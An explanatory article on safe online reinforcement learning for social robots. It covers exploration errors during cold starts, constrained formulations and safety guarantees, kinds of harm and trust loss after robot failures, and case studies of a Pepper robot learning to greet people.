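# Safe online reinforcement learning in human-robot interaction

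## What is online reinforcement learning with people, and why do early errors occur?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns how to act by trying actions and receiving a numerical score, called the reward, for what follows. When the program controls a robot that interacts with people, much of what follows is a person's response, such as answering, smiling, stepping back or walking away. In online learning, the robot updates its behaviour from these interactions as they happen. Safe online reinforcement learning is an attempt to do this without harming or offending the people the robot learns from.

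The method is appealing because nobody has to specify in advance how the robot should treat each person. In *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, a survey of studies with physical robots and human users, Akalin and Loutfi (2021) point out that writing rules by hand takes a lot of work when people's needs keep changing, and that a learning robot can learn to behave differently with each user. However, a robot that starts with no knowledge of its task tends to make its worst choices first.

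### The learning loop

Suppose a museum puts a robot in its entrance hall to greet visitors. When a visitor comes in, the robot uses its cameras and microphones to detect how far away she is, whether she is alone and whether she is talking to someone. This information is the state. The robot then picks one of twenty actions, such as waving, saying "good morning", telling a joke or tapping her on the shoulder. Its software turns her reaction into a reward, say +1 for a reply, 0 for no response and −1 if she recoils. The state changes and the process repeats.

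The policy is the rule the robot uses to choose an action based on what it senses. The value of an action is the total reward the robot can expect after taking it, including later rewards. The robot does not know the true values, so it estimates them from the rewards it has received so far. It therefore has to divide its choices between actions that have worked and actions whose results are still uncertain. Trying the uncertain ones to learn from them is called exploration.

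The standard mathematical description of this loop is the Markov decision process. It has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that sets how much later rewards count. The robot's aim is a policy with the highest expected return, where the return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

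"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. This is a strong assumption with people. A visitor whom the robot startled yesterday will probably react differently from a newcomer, but the model treats the two alike unless the state includes yesterday's encounter.

A bandit is a simpler problem, in which each choice earns an immediate reward and is not modelled as affecting later situations. Akalin and Loutfi list several social robots that work this way, including a chess companion for children that chose among ways of being supportive. Its reward was the change in the probability that the child was in a good mood. A bandit has less to learn than a full Markov decision process, which matters when every data point requires an encounter with a person, but it does not account for later consequences. If two visitors recoil from a tap on the shoulder, and one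 recovers in a second while the other never comes back, the bandit records a reward of −1 for both.

Robots can also learn offline. Engineers collect a data set, train a policy on it and install the policy, which then stays fixed while people use the robot. Online learning can start from scratch, with a policy that has no task knowledge and whose first choices are close to random, or from a warm start, with a policy, data set or model that the engineers already have. The cold start is the period of the first interactions, when the learner has little or no data. An early error is a harmful or socially inappropriate action that the robot takes because its policy has not yet learned to avoid it.

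### Why the first choices go wrong

Suppose one of the greeter's twenty actions, the tap on the shoulder, is unsuitable. If the robot chooses at random, each choice has a 0.95 chance of being acceptable, and the chance that fifty in a row are acceptable is 0.95^50, or about 8%. The robot is therefore about 92% likely to tap at least one of its first fifty visitors, and on average it will tap two or three. By the fourteenth visitor, an error is more likely than not. The 5% error rate is invented, but the conclusion does not depend heavily on it. If 1% of choices were unsuitable, the chance of at least one error in fifty would still be about 40%.

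The usual remedy is to make the robot's choices less random as data come in. Under the ε-greedy rule, the robot picks at random with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the action with the highest estimated value. If ε is 0.1 and the estimates are right, the robot chooses at random one time in ten, and one in twenty of those random choices is the tap, so the error rate falls from 5% to 0.5%. At the start, however, every estimate is zero, so all twenty actions tie for the highest value. Breaking the tie at random makes the error rate 5% again. The estimate for the tap drops below zero only after the robot taps someone and the person recoils.

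If a visitor replies to the robot's first wave, waving gets the highest estimate and the robot mostly repeats it, so the error rate drops before any error has happened. But the robot still has no evidence against the tap, so it is as likely to choose the tap as any other greeting when it explores. Where visitors' responses are mixed and no greeting stands out, the robot's choices stay close to random for longer. If the right greeting depends on the state, the robot also has to gather evidence for each kind of situation it distinguishes, except where the program can generalise from one to another. Plain ε-greedy ignores the estimates whenever it explores, so the robot goes on tapping one visitor in two hundred long after it has enough evidence against the tap. Programmers can reduce these later errors by shrinking ε over time, but this doesn't prevent the first ones.

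Model-free methods learn from outcomes without building a model that predicts them. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) argues that, without prior knowledge, such a learner avoids a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action or a similar one. *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors* (Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues, 2023) applies this argument to robots that share a space with people. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj and colleagues, 2020) concludes that a learner must fail a few times if it trains purely online and its only safety information is a signal that a failure has occurred. A better algorithm does not remove this limit, because the limit comes from the information the learner has. These arguments depend on the learner having no prior knowledge, and most known remedies supply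 some.

A heavy penalty does not ensure that a learner stops after its first error. Saunders and colleagues trained programs on three Atari video games and labelled certain outcomes catastrophic, such as moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong. In one version of the experiment, the programs were penalized for each catastrophe but not prevented from causing it. The penalty in Pong was larger than the best score the program could earn, so causing a catastrophe could never benefit it. Even so, the rate of catastrophes fell and then levelled off above zero, because the program kept forgetting how heavily that area was penalized and had to enter it again to relearn. A museum robot greets far fewer visitors than a game program gets trials, so forgetting is probably a smaller concern for the robot than its first errors.

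### A limit on cost

The greeter's single reward mixes welcome and offence, so that enough replies can pay for a recoil. The constrained Markov decision process keeps separate accounts. Alongside the reward, the designer defines a cost, say 1 for each recoil, and sets a limit d. In the formulation that Zhao, He and colleagues (2023) give in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, the task is then to

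maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where J(π) is the expected discounted sum of rewards under the policy π and C(π) is the expected discounted sum of costs. Leaving the discount aside, if d is one recoil a day, the solution is the policy that draws the most replies among all those that cause, on average, at most one recoil a day.

Learning produces a sequence of policies, π₁, π₂, ..., πₙ, one after each update. The constraint as written applies only to the solution, πₙ, but a real robot also uses every earlier policy to interact with people. A robot greeter that taps every visitor for a month and then settles on waving would therefore still solve the problem as written.

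Simulations support this. In the *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) experiments on Safety Gym, a set of virtual tasks for comparing safe-learning algorithms, conventional algorithms repeatedly broke the limit, especially early in training. Two of these algorithms were designed for constrained problems. *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (2024) reports that two rival constrained methods needed roughly 1.5 million of their 5 million training steps to meet the limit, while the paper's own algorithm stayed within it throughout. Training steps can't be converted into a number of encounters with visitors, but the two rival methods exceeded the limit for nearly a third of their training before they satisfied it.

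### Three promises of safety

Saying that a robot "learns safely" could mean that it will be safe once it has finished learning, safe on average while learning, or safe at every step. The literature does not always distinguish these meanings. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the field is difficult to get an overview of because researchers formulate the safety constraint in so many ways.

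A method is safe at the end if its final policy meets the limit. Published comparisons often test little more than this. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) reports that many benchmarks rank algorithms by the reward and cost of the final policy.

Safe on average while learning means that a limit also holds during training, but applies to an average, taken either over all of training or over the episodes that each successive policy would produce. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) adds up the violations during learning and treats the total as a quantity to minimise, separate from the reward lost. Some benchmarks report a cost rate, which is the total cost during training divided by the number of steps. Such averages can hide early errors. A robot that causes fifty recoils in its first thousand encounters and none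 in the next 99,000 has a cost rate of 0.05%. Eckel and colleagues add that equal totals can conceal very different patterns. They propose measuring the longest unbroken run of violations in each third of training, because most exploration happens at the beginning. In the museum, that measure would distinguish ten visitors who each step back once from one child whom the robot follows round the hall.

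Limiting average damage over episodes has a similar weakness, even after learning has finished. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a toy problem in which each move left brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, and moving right ends the episode. If the limit on expected damage is 5, the best policy moves left with probability 5/6 at each step. Its damage averages exactly 5, but one episode in six ends with none and about 13% end with more than ten units, over twice the limit.

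Safety at every step means that no action exceeds the limit, from the first interaction onward. Zhao and colleagues consider this definition natural for preventing collisions and for ensuring that a robot lets go of a glass only above a stable surface. For serious harms, this is surely what most people mean by "safe". It also requires the most preparation. Some methods define a set of safe policies in advance, which takes considerable knowledge of the environment. Others start with a safe policy and allow new behaviour only as the data confirm that it is safe. Both kinds explore less than an unrestricted learner.

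Even guarantees about average safety depend on what is known before learning starts. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) considers a learner that must keep the expected cost of every episode within a limit. The learner can do this with high probability if it starts with a policy known to be strictly safe. If such a policy is only known to exist, the weaker aim is to keep the total violation bounded.

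Five years later the picture was much the same. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write that constrained methods generally do not guarantee the limit throughout learning, and they prove a bound for a method of their own. Let V₀ be the amount by which the initial policy exceeds the limit, zero or negative if the policy is safe. With high probability, the excess after t updates is at most

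Π·V₀ + (1 − Π)·c,

where Π shrinks from 1 towards 0 as the updates accumulate, and c is a margin of error that gets smaller with less biased estimates and more trial runs per update. A robot that starts safe stays within the margin all the way through. A robot that starts unsafe gets safer at a known rate, and the people it meets first bear most of the excess. Mestres and colleagues trained their policies in simulation before transferring them to a humanoid and a small drone, and they acknowledge that their practical implementation did not meet some of the theory's assumptions.

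### What learning with people requires

The formal work doesn't settle which guarantee a robot should give the people around it. In *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance*, Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues (2019) set out three requirements before introducing SPARC, a method in which a teacher vets each of the robot's actions. The robot must behave acceptably at all times, from the start of learning. It must learn quickly, because gathering data from interactions with people is slow and costly. Teaching it must also be practical for the people who know what it should do, such as schoolteachers and therapists, who are not roboticists and have their own routines.

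The requirement of acceptable behaviour is similar to a guarantee of safety at every step, but it covers social conduct as well as physical harm. It is more lenient in one respect, since behaviour such as a dull greeting is acceptable even though it is not perfectly appropriate.

Senft and colleagues argue that trial and error conflicts with this requirement because it involves exploring and learning from errors, so it works well only where exploration and recovery are both fast and easy. Researchers therefore usually train such learners in simulators. But simulators do not reproduce the complexity and unpredictability of human behaviour well enough, so the robot must still learn with real people, where recovery is difficult and sometimes impossible. Nearly all interaction with a robot needs some trust. If a person loses that trust because the robot behaves badly, the interaction breaks down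 and often nobody can restore it, whereas a video game can restart after a catastrophe with no lasting effects. The strength of this argument depends on how often people forgive a robot, which is an empirical question.

Trial and error also conflicts with the need to learn quickly, because it usually takes many trials. Akalin and Loutfi report that long online training bores and tires users and wears out the robot's hardware. They also report that human teachers give less feedback as training goes on, and give more praise than punishment, so the robot may get the least feedback on the actions it most needs to stop taking.

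The simplest way to make fewer errors is to explore less, but this also slows learning. With ε at 0.1, the greeter tries each of its twenty actions through exploration about once every 200 visitors, so ten trials of an action take about 2,000 visitors. Cutting ε to 0.01 makes exploratory errors ten times rarer but raises the number of visitors needed to about 20,000.

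## What counts as harm in an interaction, and how much do early errors cost?

The museum greeter records a cost of 1 for every recoil, whether it hit the visitor, came too close, or told a joke while she was getting bad news on the phone. Some harms produce no recoil. The damage from an early error depends on the kind of harm and on whether the person is willing to deal with the robot again.

### Four kinds of harm

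Physical injury is the most clear-cut kind of harm. A robot arm that swings into someone's hand hurts that person, regardless of their attitude toward robots. Engineers can set limits on contact force and distance before the robot interacts with anyone.

A robot arm that stops a few centimetres from a person's face does not injure them, but they may be frightened and refuse to work beside it again. In the university lecture *Reinforcement Learning and Human-Robot Interaction*, Linard distinguishes three senses of safety. Objective safety is what happens in real situations, measured for example by the number of collisions. Normative safety means following standards and good practice. Perceived safety is a person's own sense of the risk. A new sensor that prevents collisions improves objective safety, but it does little for perceived safety if people don't believe it works. How close the robot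 comes seems to matter a good deal to perceived safety. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) cites a robot navigation experiment by Garcia and colleagues, in which trust fell more steeply when the robot invaded people's personal space than when it stopped abruptly or turned corners badly.

A socially inappropriate act breaks a norm, even if it frightens no one. A robot might interrupt a conversation, or say "well done" to a child who has just got a sum wrong. In *Examining the Impact of Robot Norm Violations on Participants' Trust, Discomfort, Behaviour* (2025), people played a competitive scavenger hunt with a robot that broke norms with one group, for instance by cheating and making loud noises, but not with a control group. The groups differed significantly in trust, enjoyment and discomfort.

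The fourth kind is harm to the purpose of the interaction. The misplaced "well done" is an example of this too, because the child may go away believing the wrong answer. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar risk in therapy and rehabilitation, where a robot may keep to the strategies a patient finds comfortable and avoid the harder ones the patient needs. The patient is content, so a reward based on smiles or time spent with the robot goes up. The harm may take weeks to show, so a bandit learner cannot detect it.

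### The same act, judged by different people

Some visitors enjoy a robot that walks up and starts talking, while others find it intrusive. Linard lists age, gender, cultural background, previous experience, knowledge and general readiness to trust among the factors that affect how safe a person feels.

*StARS* (Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how large these differences are. In the study, 444 people rated how appropriate various robot actions would be in simulated living rooms, such as vacuuming, carrying warm food or starting a conversation. Models that knew only the scene and the action predicted individual ratings poorly, with a correlation of about 0.3. When the models also used each rater's other ratings, the correlation rose to between 0.53 and 0.57, which means the variance explained rose from roughly 9% to roughly 30%. Part of the gain may come from people who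 give high or low marks to everything, since the method includes an offset for each rater. Even so, a robot that learns what the average person accepts will misjudge many individuals.

People may agree more about how a robot should move. On a second data set, about how suitably a robot moves around people in a room, models without information about the rater reached a correlation of 0.90 or more, and adding that information raised it only to between 0.92 and 0.94. But that data set has just 12 raters and differs from the first in other ways.

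Ozbey and colleagues split their data by rating rather than by person, so the models were mostly predicting the judgements of people whose other ratings were in the training data. A first-time visitor to the museum has given no ratings, so the greeter has to rely on what suits people in general or find out what suits her by trying.

### What one failure does to trust

Most experiments on robot errors measure the harm as a loss of trust. This measure is imperfect because less trust can be the right response to an unreliable robot, and trusting a robot beyond its abilities is dangerous. But trust affects whether a person will keep interacting with the robot, which the robot needs in order to learn.

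A single failure can lower people's trust in a robot. In *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette and Wagner (2015) had robots guide people through a navigation task that put them at some risk, and varied the robots' performance. After one failure, participants trusted the robot significantly less in the second round.

The size of the loss depends on the type of failure. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed 326 people online videos of a robot arm whose task was to put a plastic bottle in the bin. Before each video, participants bet $2 of their $10 payment on either the robot or a coin toss, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Confidence counted as positive for bets on the robot and negative for bets on the coin, so scores ranged from −5 to +5. The first video showed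 a failure, a failure followed immediately by a success, or a plain success. For the groups that saw only a failure, the average score changed as follows.

| What the robot did | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle about without gripping it | −3.40 |
| Froze for 15 seconds, then gave up | −2.46 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 |
| Put a reusable thermos in the bin | +0.19 |

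Each group had about 30 people, and the difference between the five failures fell just short of the study's significance threshold after correction for multiple tests. Viewers of the thermos failure were also less forgiving than the result suggests, because 42% of them thought the robot had done its job. Still, the ordering is a reason to be careful about using trust to measure harm. Throwing away someone's thermos does more damage than failing to pick up a bottle, yet it didn't make viewers less willing to bet on the robot.

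A bet on the bottle also doesn't show whether people would be comfortable near the robot. *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), a pilot study of spoken collaboration with a fully autonomous robot, found that when delays and recognition errors spoiled the interaction, the emotional side of trust suffered more than people's judgements of the robot's reliability. If this holds more widely, reliability scores understate the harm from awkward social behaviour, which would make up much of what an untrained greeter does.

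### Early errors and late ones

A learner makes most of its errors at the start, so it matters whether an early error does more harm than a late one. Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, had people operate a robot whose autonomous mode became unreliable at different points in the run. These drops changed people's trust in the robot, as well as how often and when they switched the autonomous mode on or off. A 2013 follow-up that measured trust in real time found that early drops in reliability reduced trust, but that questionnaires given after the run, the usual method, did not show the loss. Experiments that measure trust only at the end are therefore likely to underestimate the harm from early errors.

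In a laboratory study, Tabatabaei and colleagues repeatedly asked 54 people how much they trusted a one-armed robot. Each person solved six tangram puzzles with the robot, using flat pieces to fill a given outline. The first puzzle went smoothly. In the second, fourth and sixth, the robot froze, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to pick one up. Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 6.66 after the first puzzle and 5.69 after the first failure. After that, the number of failures had no significant effect on trust. Tabatabaei and colleagues also cite work by Nesset and colleagues in which the first failure caused the sharpest fall in trust.

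In both cases "first" means the first failure, which may not happen at the first meeting. Everyone in the tangram experiment had watched the robot complete a puzzle without mistakes, and the experimenters had warned them that it might make minor errors. A robot that learns from scratch may have no such record of success. Its users might expect little and be hard to disappoint, or they might give up on it at once, and this experiment does not show which. Late errors also do harm, because people tend to give a robot's most recent performance extra weight when they judge it.

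### Whether people forgive

Senft and colleagues argued against trial and error partly on the grounds that a robot often cannot regain the trust it loses. The best support for this claim comes from work by Esterwood and Robert, in which people did a task with a robot colleague that sometimes made errors and then tried to repair the damage. The blogger Gaskell gives the sample size as 240 people. The robot's apologies, denials, explanations and promises all failed to restore trust fully after three errors, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot*.

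Doing the task correctly seems to restore people's confidence in a robot better than talking about it does. In Violette and colleagues' experiment, all participants watched two successful runs after the first video. By then, 95% were betting on the robot with a confidence of at least 3 out of 5, and even the group that had seen it fumble the bottle rated it above their starting point. People who had seen only a failure in the first video still scored lower than the rest, at 3.88 against 4.58. But they had seen two successes while the others had seen three, so the gap may not be a lasting effect of the failure. When the robot failed and then succeeded within the same video, the failure made no detectable difference.

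Trust can grow even while errors continue. Tabatabaei and colleagues describe a study by Alzahrani and colleagues in which people came to trust a small humanoid robot more over several sessions, although its error rate stayed constant, and another in which professional dancers came to trust an unpredictable robot as they learned to anticipate it. In *To Err Is Robot*, Mirnig, Stollnberger and colleagues (2017) programmed technical faults and breaches of social norms into a humanoid robot's routine. Participants liked the faulty robot better than the flawless one and did not rate it as less intelligent. But a person can like a clumsy robot without trusting it or wanting its help.

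"Often cannot be recovered" is therefore too strong as a general claim. People readily forgive harmless task failures once the robot performs well. But the tangram experiment deliberately used failures that could not hurt anyone, and Violette and colleagues' participants were watching a video. None of these experiments tested whether people forgive a robot that has injured them or set back a child's therapy.

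Recovery also requires the person to stay. Violette and colleagues paid people to watch two more videos, but a museum visitor can walk out after the robot greeter taps her on the shoulder and never see it improve. Even if she stays, she may not see a run of successes if the robot's next choice is also close to random.

Acknowledging the error sometimes helps. In the tangram experiment, people trusted the robot more after a misplaced piece or a failed grasp if it said that something might have gone wrong, even when it could not say what. An apology made no significant difference when the robot had frozen. *When should a robot apologize* found that a delayed attempt at repair worked better than an early one. But an untrained robot doesn't know the tap was wrong, so it can apologise only if it can tell from the visitor's reaction that it has made an error.

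An honest explanation of an exploratory error may also fail to fully repair trust. In *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), a human or robot partner led people into a hazard, then explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had knowingly taken the fastest route despite the risk. The first explanation repaired every aspect of trust that the study measured, while the second repaired only people's belief in the partner's ability, not in its goodwill or integrity. It made no difference whether the partner was a human or a robot. Exploration arguably resembles the second case. The greeter taps a visitor because its designers decided that trying uncertain actions was worth the risk, and people may find that harder to forgive than a faulty sensor.

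### Exploring with the same person for months

Andriella and colleagues recommend that robots that adapt to one person over a long period continue some exploration throughout deployment, rather than stop early to avoid errors. In the first sessions the robot has little data and may misread ambiguous signals such as a hesitation or a glance. Suppose a tutoring robot takes a shy child for a weak reader and gives her easy texts. She reads them without trouble, as the robot predicted, so its own measures don't reveal the mistake, and she never gets the chance to show that she could manage harder ones. People also change, and an estimate that was right in March may be wrong by June. To keep exploring, the robot could, for example, try a different strategy from time to time, introduce new content or ask the user directly.

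Andriella and colleagues also warn that exploration can itself do harm. Unpredictability may be especially stressful for autistic children, and unstructured exploration can undermine their psychological safety and progress in therapy. An ε-greedy robot's random choices would be unstructured in this sense even if each action were harmless on its own. They propose bounded exploration, in which the robot introduces novelty gradually and openly and, where appropriate, together with a caregiver or clinician. For example, a therapy robot might add one new game at the end of a familiar session, after telling the child and agreeing it with the therapist.

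Andriella and colleagues based the proposal on expert debates and a reading of the literature, and did not test it in a trial. It is still unclear how much novelty a particular child can tolerate and how much the robot needs to correct a wrong estimate. The robot may need more than some children can tolerate.

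## Why are many sensors and many possible actions hard to learn from few interactions?

A robot has to explore more when it has more possible actions and more kinds of situation to tell apart. The tutoring robot that Senft and colleagues used to test SPARC had 655 actions, such as moving one animal towards another on a touchscreen or congratulating the child. Its state consisted of 210 numbers, including each animal's energy and the time since the child last touched something.

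### Counting the trials

Suppose a robot with 655 actions distinguishes only two kinds of situation, say whether or not the child has just made a mistake. To try every action five times in each, it needs

655 × 2 × 5 = 6,550 trials.

Every further yes-or-no distinction doubles the total. Ten distinctions make 1,024 kinds of situation, which require about 3.4 million trials.

Field studies collect far fewer than 6,550 trials. Senft and colleagues' robot learned from 25 children in a little over three hours. Judging by the sample size in their timing analysis, it carried out about 1,200 actions. At that rate, 6,550 trials would take about 135 children. The robot could learn from so few trials because a teacher chose or vetted its actions, so it did not have to try every possible one.

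If the robot picked its actions at random and the two situations were equally common, then even after 6,550 trials it would have tried about 44% of the combinations of action and situation fewer than five times, and about nine combinations not at all. Five trials are also too few to reliably detect occasional harm. An action that upsets one child in ten has a 59% chance of upsetting nobody in its first five trials.

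The calculation assumes the robot learns about each combination separately. Most learning programs generalise, so a successful "well done" in one situation raises the estimate for "well done" in similar ones. This saves many trials, but similarity becomes less useful as the number of inputs grows, a problem called the curse of dimensionality. Suppose a robot's past experiences are spread evenly over the range of every input, and it estimates the value of an action from the nearest 1% of them. With two inputs, a square that covers a tenth of each range contains 1% of the experiences. With 210 inputs, the equivalent box has to cover about 98% of every range, so the "nearest" experiences can differ from the present situation in almost any respect. Real inputs are less scattered because many of them vary together, and programs can exploit these patterns.

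### Late, wrong and missing information

The count also depends on each trial giving a clear result, but the reward often comes late. Akalin and Loutfi point out that people's social signals change slowly, so a robot that uses them as its reward may go a long time without learning anything. If the museum greeter acts every seven seconds and a visitor's smile fades over twenty, any of the last three actions could be the cause. One study in their survey dealt with delay by letting praise affect the estimates for actions over a longer period than criticism.

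More sensors can give the robot more complete information, but each one can also be wrong. If a robot reads each of nine things correctly 98.4% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all nine right about 86% of the time. With 81 things, it gets them all right only 27% of the time. A misreading can also corrupt what the robot learns. If the greeter mistakes a grimace for a smile, it records a reward for the action that caused the grimace.

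Akalin and Loutfi note that psychological states affect how people behave, but a robot cannot observe them directly. In a partially observable Markov decision process, the robot keeps a probability for each hidden state and updates it with every observation. Suppose one visitor in five is open to a chat, and these visitors smile at the robot 60% of the time, while the others smile 30% of the time. After a smile, the probability that the visitor is open to a chat rises from 20% to only 33%. The robot then has to learn what to do at each level of probability, which makes the problem even larger. Akalin and Loutfi found only two studies of social robots that used this approach. Other researchers give the program several recent camera images at once, or a network with a memory, so that it can use what has just happened.

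People also change in response to the robot. A visitor who finds the first joke funny may tire of the third, and regular visitors learn what to expect. Data collected early, when the robot acts almost at random, may therefore be a poor guide to how people will react once it behaves better.

### Fourteen days of handshakes

*Robot gains Social Intelligence through Multimodal Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qureshi, Nakamura and colleagues, 2017) describes how Pepper, a humanoid robot, learned to greet members of the public by trial and error, with camera images as its input. Pepper learned in a cafeteria, a department reception and several common rooms.

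The robot had four actions. It could wait, moving its head at random. It could look for the source of a sound or movement and follow any person it found there with its head. It could wave and say hello. It could hold out its right hand for a few seconds to offer a handshake. If a touch sensor under its woollen glove detected contact, the robot gripped the person's hand and said "Nice to meet you".

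For each decision, the program took the eight latest greyscale images from a camera in the robot's forehead and the eight latest from a depth sensor behind its eyes. It shrank each image to 198 by 198 pixels, which left about 627,000 numbers in total. The program was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action in the present state. It processed the greyscale and depth images in separate streams. Each stream passed its images through layers of filters, reduced them to 256 numbers, and produced a value for each of the four actions. The program put the two sets of values on a common scale, averaged them and, except when exploring, chose the action with the highest average.

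A handshake earned a reward of 1, an unanswered offer earned −0.1, and the other three actions earned 0. In training, the network adjusted its estimate for each recorded action towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest value that the network gives to any action there. The discount factor γ was 0.99. Suppose the robot waves, a visitor comes over, and the network values a handshake in this new state at 0.6. The target for the wave is then 0 + 0.99 × 0.6, or about 0.59, so the wave gets credit for the handshake it made possible. The value for the next state came from an older copy of the network, refreshed once a day, which makes training more stable.

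Each day the robot interacted with the public for about four hours and stored what happened. It then went to a resting position while the program trained the network on random samples from the stored data. Qureshi and colleagues separated the two stages because a robot that paused to train would keep people waiting. But the network learned nothing during the interactions, so the robot could repeat an early mistake for the rest of the session.

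The rewards also determined how readily the robot would risk a refusal. Qureshi and colleagues compared penalties from 0 to −1 for a failed handshake. With no penalty the robot always tried to shake hands, and with −1 it tended not to try. Human judges approved most of the choices it made with a penalty of −0.1. At that penalty, ignoring later rewards, offering a handshake increases the robot's reward on average if more than one offer in eleven succeeds. No version penalized waving or staring at someone who wanted to be left alone.

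The robot explored with the ε-greedy rule. The plan was to lower ε steadily from 1 to 0.1 over 28,000 steps, but a slow wireless connection limited the robot to 13,938 steps in the fourteen days. ε had therefore fallen only to about 0.55 by the end. It averaged about 0.78 over the whole period, so the robot chose roughly 10,800 of its actions at random.

Qureshi and colleagues tested the trained network on 560 new scenes. They showed three volunteers each scene with the action the network chose, and asked whether the choice was right. They report an accuracy of 95.3%, but their other figures suggest that this counts each scene as four yes-or-no decisions, one per action. The volunteers apparently accepted the robot's choice in 90.7% of scenes, the figure reported as the true positive rate. That rate was 71.8% with the greyscale stream alone and 66.2% with the depth stream alone, so a second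 kind of sensor helped a good deal. The volunteers saw the robot's choice before judging it, which may have made them lenient.

Qureshi and colleagues did not report how many errors the robot made while learning. They recorded every unanswered handshake, because the reward depended on it, but published only the network's performance on the test scenes after each day of training. They also did not measure whether the robot annoyed or alarmed anyone.

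*Intrinsically motivated reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction in the real-world* (Qureshi, Nakamura and colleagues, 2018) reports a later experiment in which the robot chose its actions at random for a day in a public place, and 17% of its handshake offers succeeded. If the same rate held during the original fourteen days, random choices alone produced about 2,200 failed offers. Many of these were probably harmless, since a robot that acts at random also holds out its hand when nobody is there. The robot's actions were also mild, and because there were only four, each could be tried thousands of times. Spread evenly over 655 actions, the same 13,938 steps would give each action about 21 trials.

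### Adding attention and prediction

In *Show, Attend and Interact* (Qureshi, Nakamura and colleagues, 2017), the network divided its representation of each image into 49 regions and gave each an attention weight. The robot also turned its head or body towards the region with the greatest weight. The program also had a short-term memory. The paper gives the same numbers of steps and images as the original study, so it probably used the same fourteen days of data.

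The more complex network needed more examples. It chose acceptably in 82.7% of test scenes when trained on the original images. This rose to 90.5%, about the same as the original network, after Qureshi and colleagues doubled the data by cropping and mirroring the images. But in public, 74% of its handshake offers succeeded, compared with 48% for the original network. People may respond better when they can see whom the robot is addressing, and the test scenes could not measure this.

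The 2018 study addressed the shortage of rewards. A second network predicted whether the robot's next action would lead to a handshake, eye contact or a smile. The robot received a reward of 1 if all three predictions were right, −0.1 if all were wrong, and 0 otherwise. It could therefore receive a reward without shaking anyone's hand, for example when the network correctly predicted that a person walking away would do none of the three. Qureshi and colleagues trained this version on the original recordings, so the robot did not have to explore randomly with the public again.

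Judges accepted 96.8% of the robot's choices in the test scenes, but only 51% of its handshake offers in public succeeded. One reason for the gap is that the robot did not remember whom it had already greeted. If someone shook its hand and stayed where they were, the robot saw a person in front of it and offered its hand again. After a few seconds, people stopped responding. A judge might reasonably approve of the second offer, because the test scene does not include the first.

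Heavier penalties for wrong predictions made the robot wait most of the time, since people's behaviour is easy to predict when the robot leaves them alone. Waiting makes the robot less intrusive, but it then rarely greets anyone, which is its job.

### Making the problem smaller

Designers can reduce the number of trials by deciding some things in advance. Cuayáhuitl (2019) did this in *A Data-Efficient Deep Learning Approach for Deployable Multimodal Social Robots* with a Pepper robot that spoke and gestured while playing noughts and crosses. The robot could also play a larger version with nine grids and 81 squares in total.

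The designer can first choose which features to include in the state. For the small game, Cuayáhuitl used 73 features: nine for the robot's moves, nine for the person's, nine for when the moves occurred, 39 for spoken words and seven for commands such as gestures. The large game required 289. Even 73 yes-or-no features have more than 10²¹ possible combinations, but camera pixels have far more. Senft and colleagues let the teacher select the relevant features for each action, so their program compared situations only on those features.

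If the designer leaves out a feature that matters, more data will not fix the problem. Suppose the greeter's joke earns an average of 0.8 from most visitors, but the one in ten who is on the phone always recoils, which scores −1. The joke then averages 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.62. If waving earns 0.5 from everyone, a robot that cannot detect phone calls will correctly learn that joking is better on average, and will keep offending the people on the phone. Cuayáhuitl's features do not include facial expressions, so his robot could not learn to treat a bored player differently from a happy one unless the player said something.

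The designer can also limit which actions are available in each state. The robot had 18 actions in the small game and 90 in the large one. A simple classifier, trained on about a dozen example dialogues, ruled out actions that were very unlikely at that point in the conversation, and the program allowed moves only into squares that appeared to be empty. It also looked one move ahead. If it could win immediately, it allowed only winning moves, and otherwise it excluded moves that would lose the game. In 3,000 simulated large games against opponents who moved at random, the version of Cuayáhuitl's program without the timing features won or drew 94%, compared with 79% for a standard deep Q-network.

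Looking ahead in this way is easy in a board game, because the program can try a move, see the result and take it back. The greeter can't undo a tap on the shoulder, so it would need a model of how visitors react. Cuayáhuitl's program also didn't apply the rule against losing moves while it was exploring. That does no harm in a simulated game, but a robot that explores with people needs such a rule most when it chooses at random.

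Restricting actions can also remove useful ones. The 18 actions included greeting the player, announcing the result and choosing each of the nine squares, but not apologising or asking which square the player had marked. If the robot misread the board, it could not learn to check with the player.

Grouping small movements into a skill further reduces the number of choices. Qureshi and colleagues' robot did not have to learn how to move each joint, because engineers had programmed the handshake as a single action. The robot could learn when to offer its hand, but it could not learn to change the movement itself. It always raised its hand to the same height, so it could not learn to hold it lower for a child.

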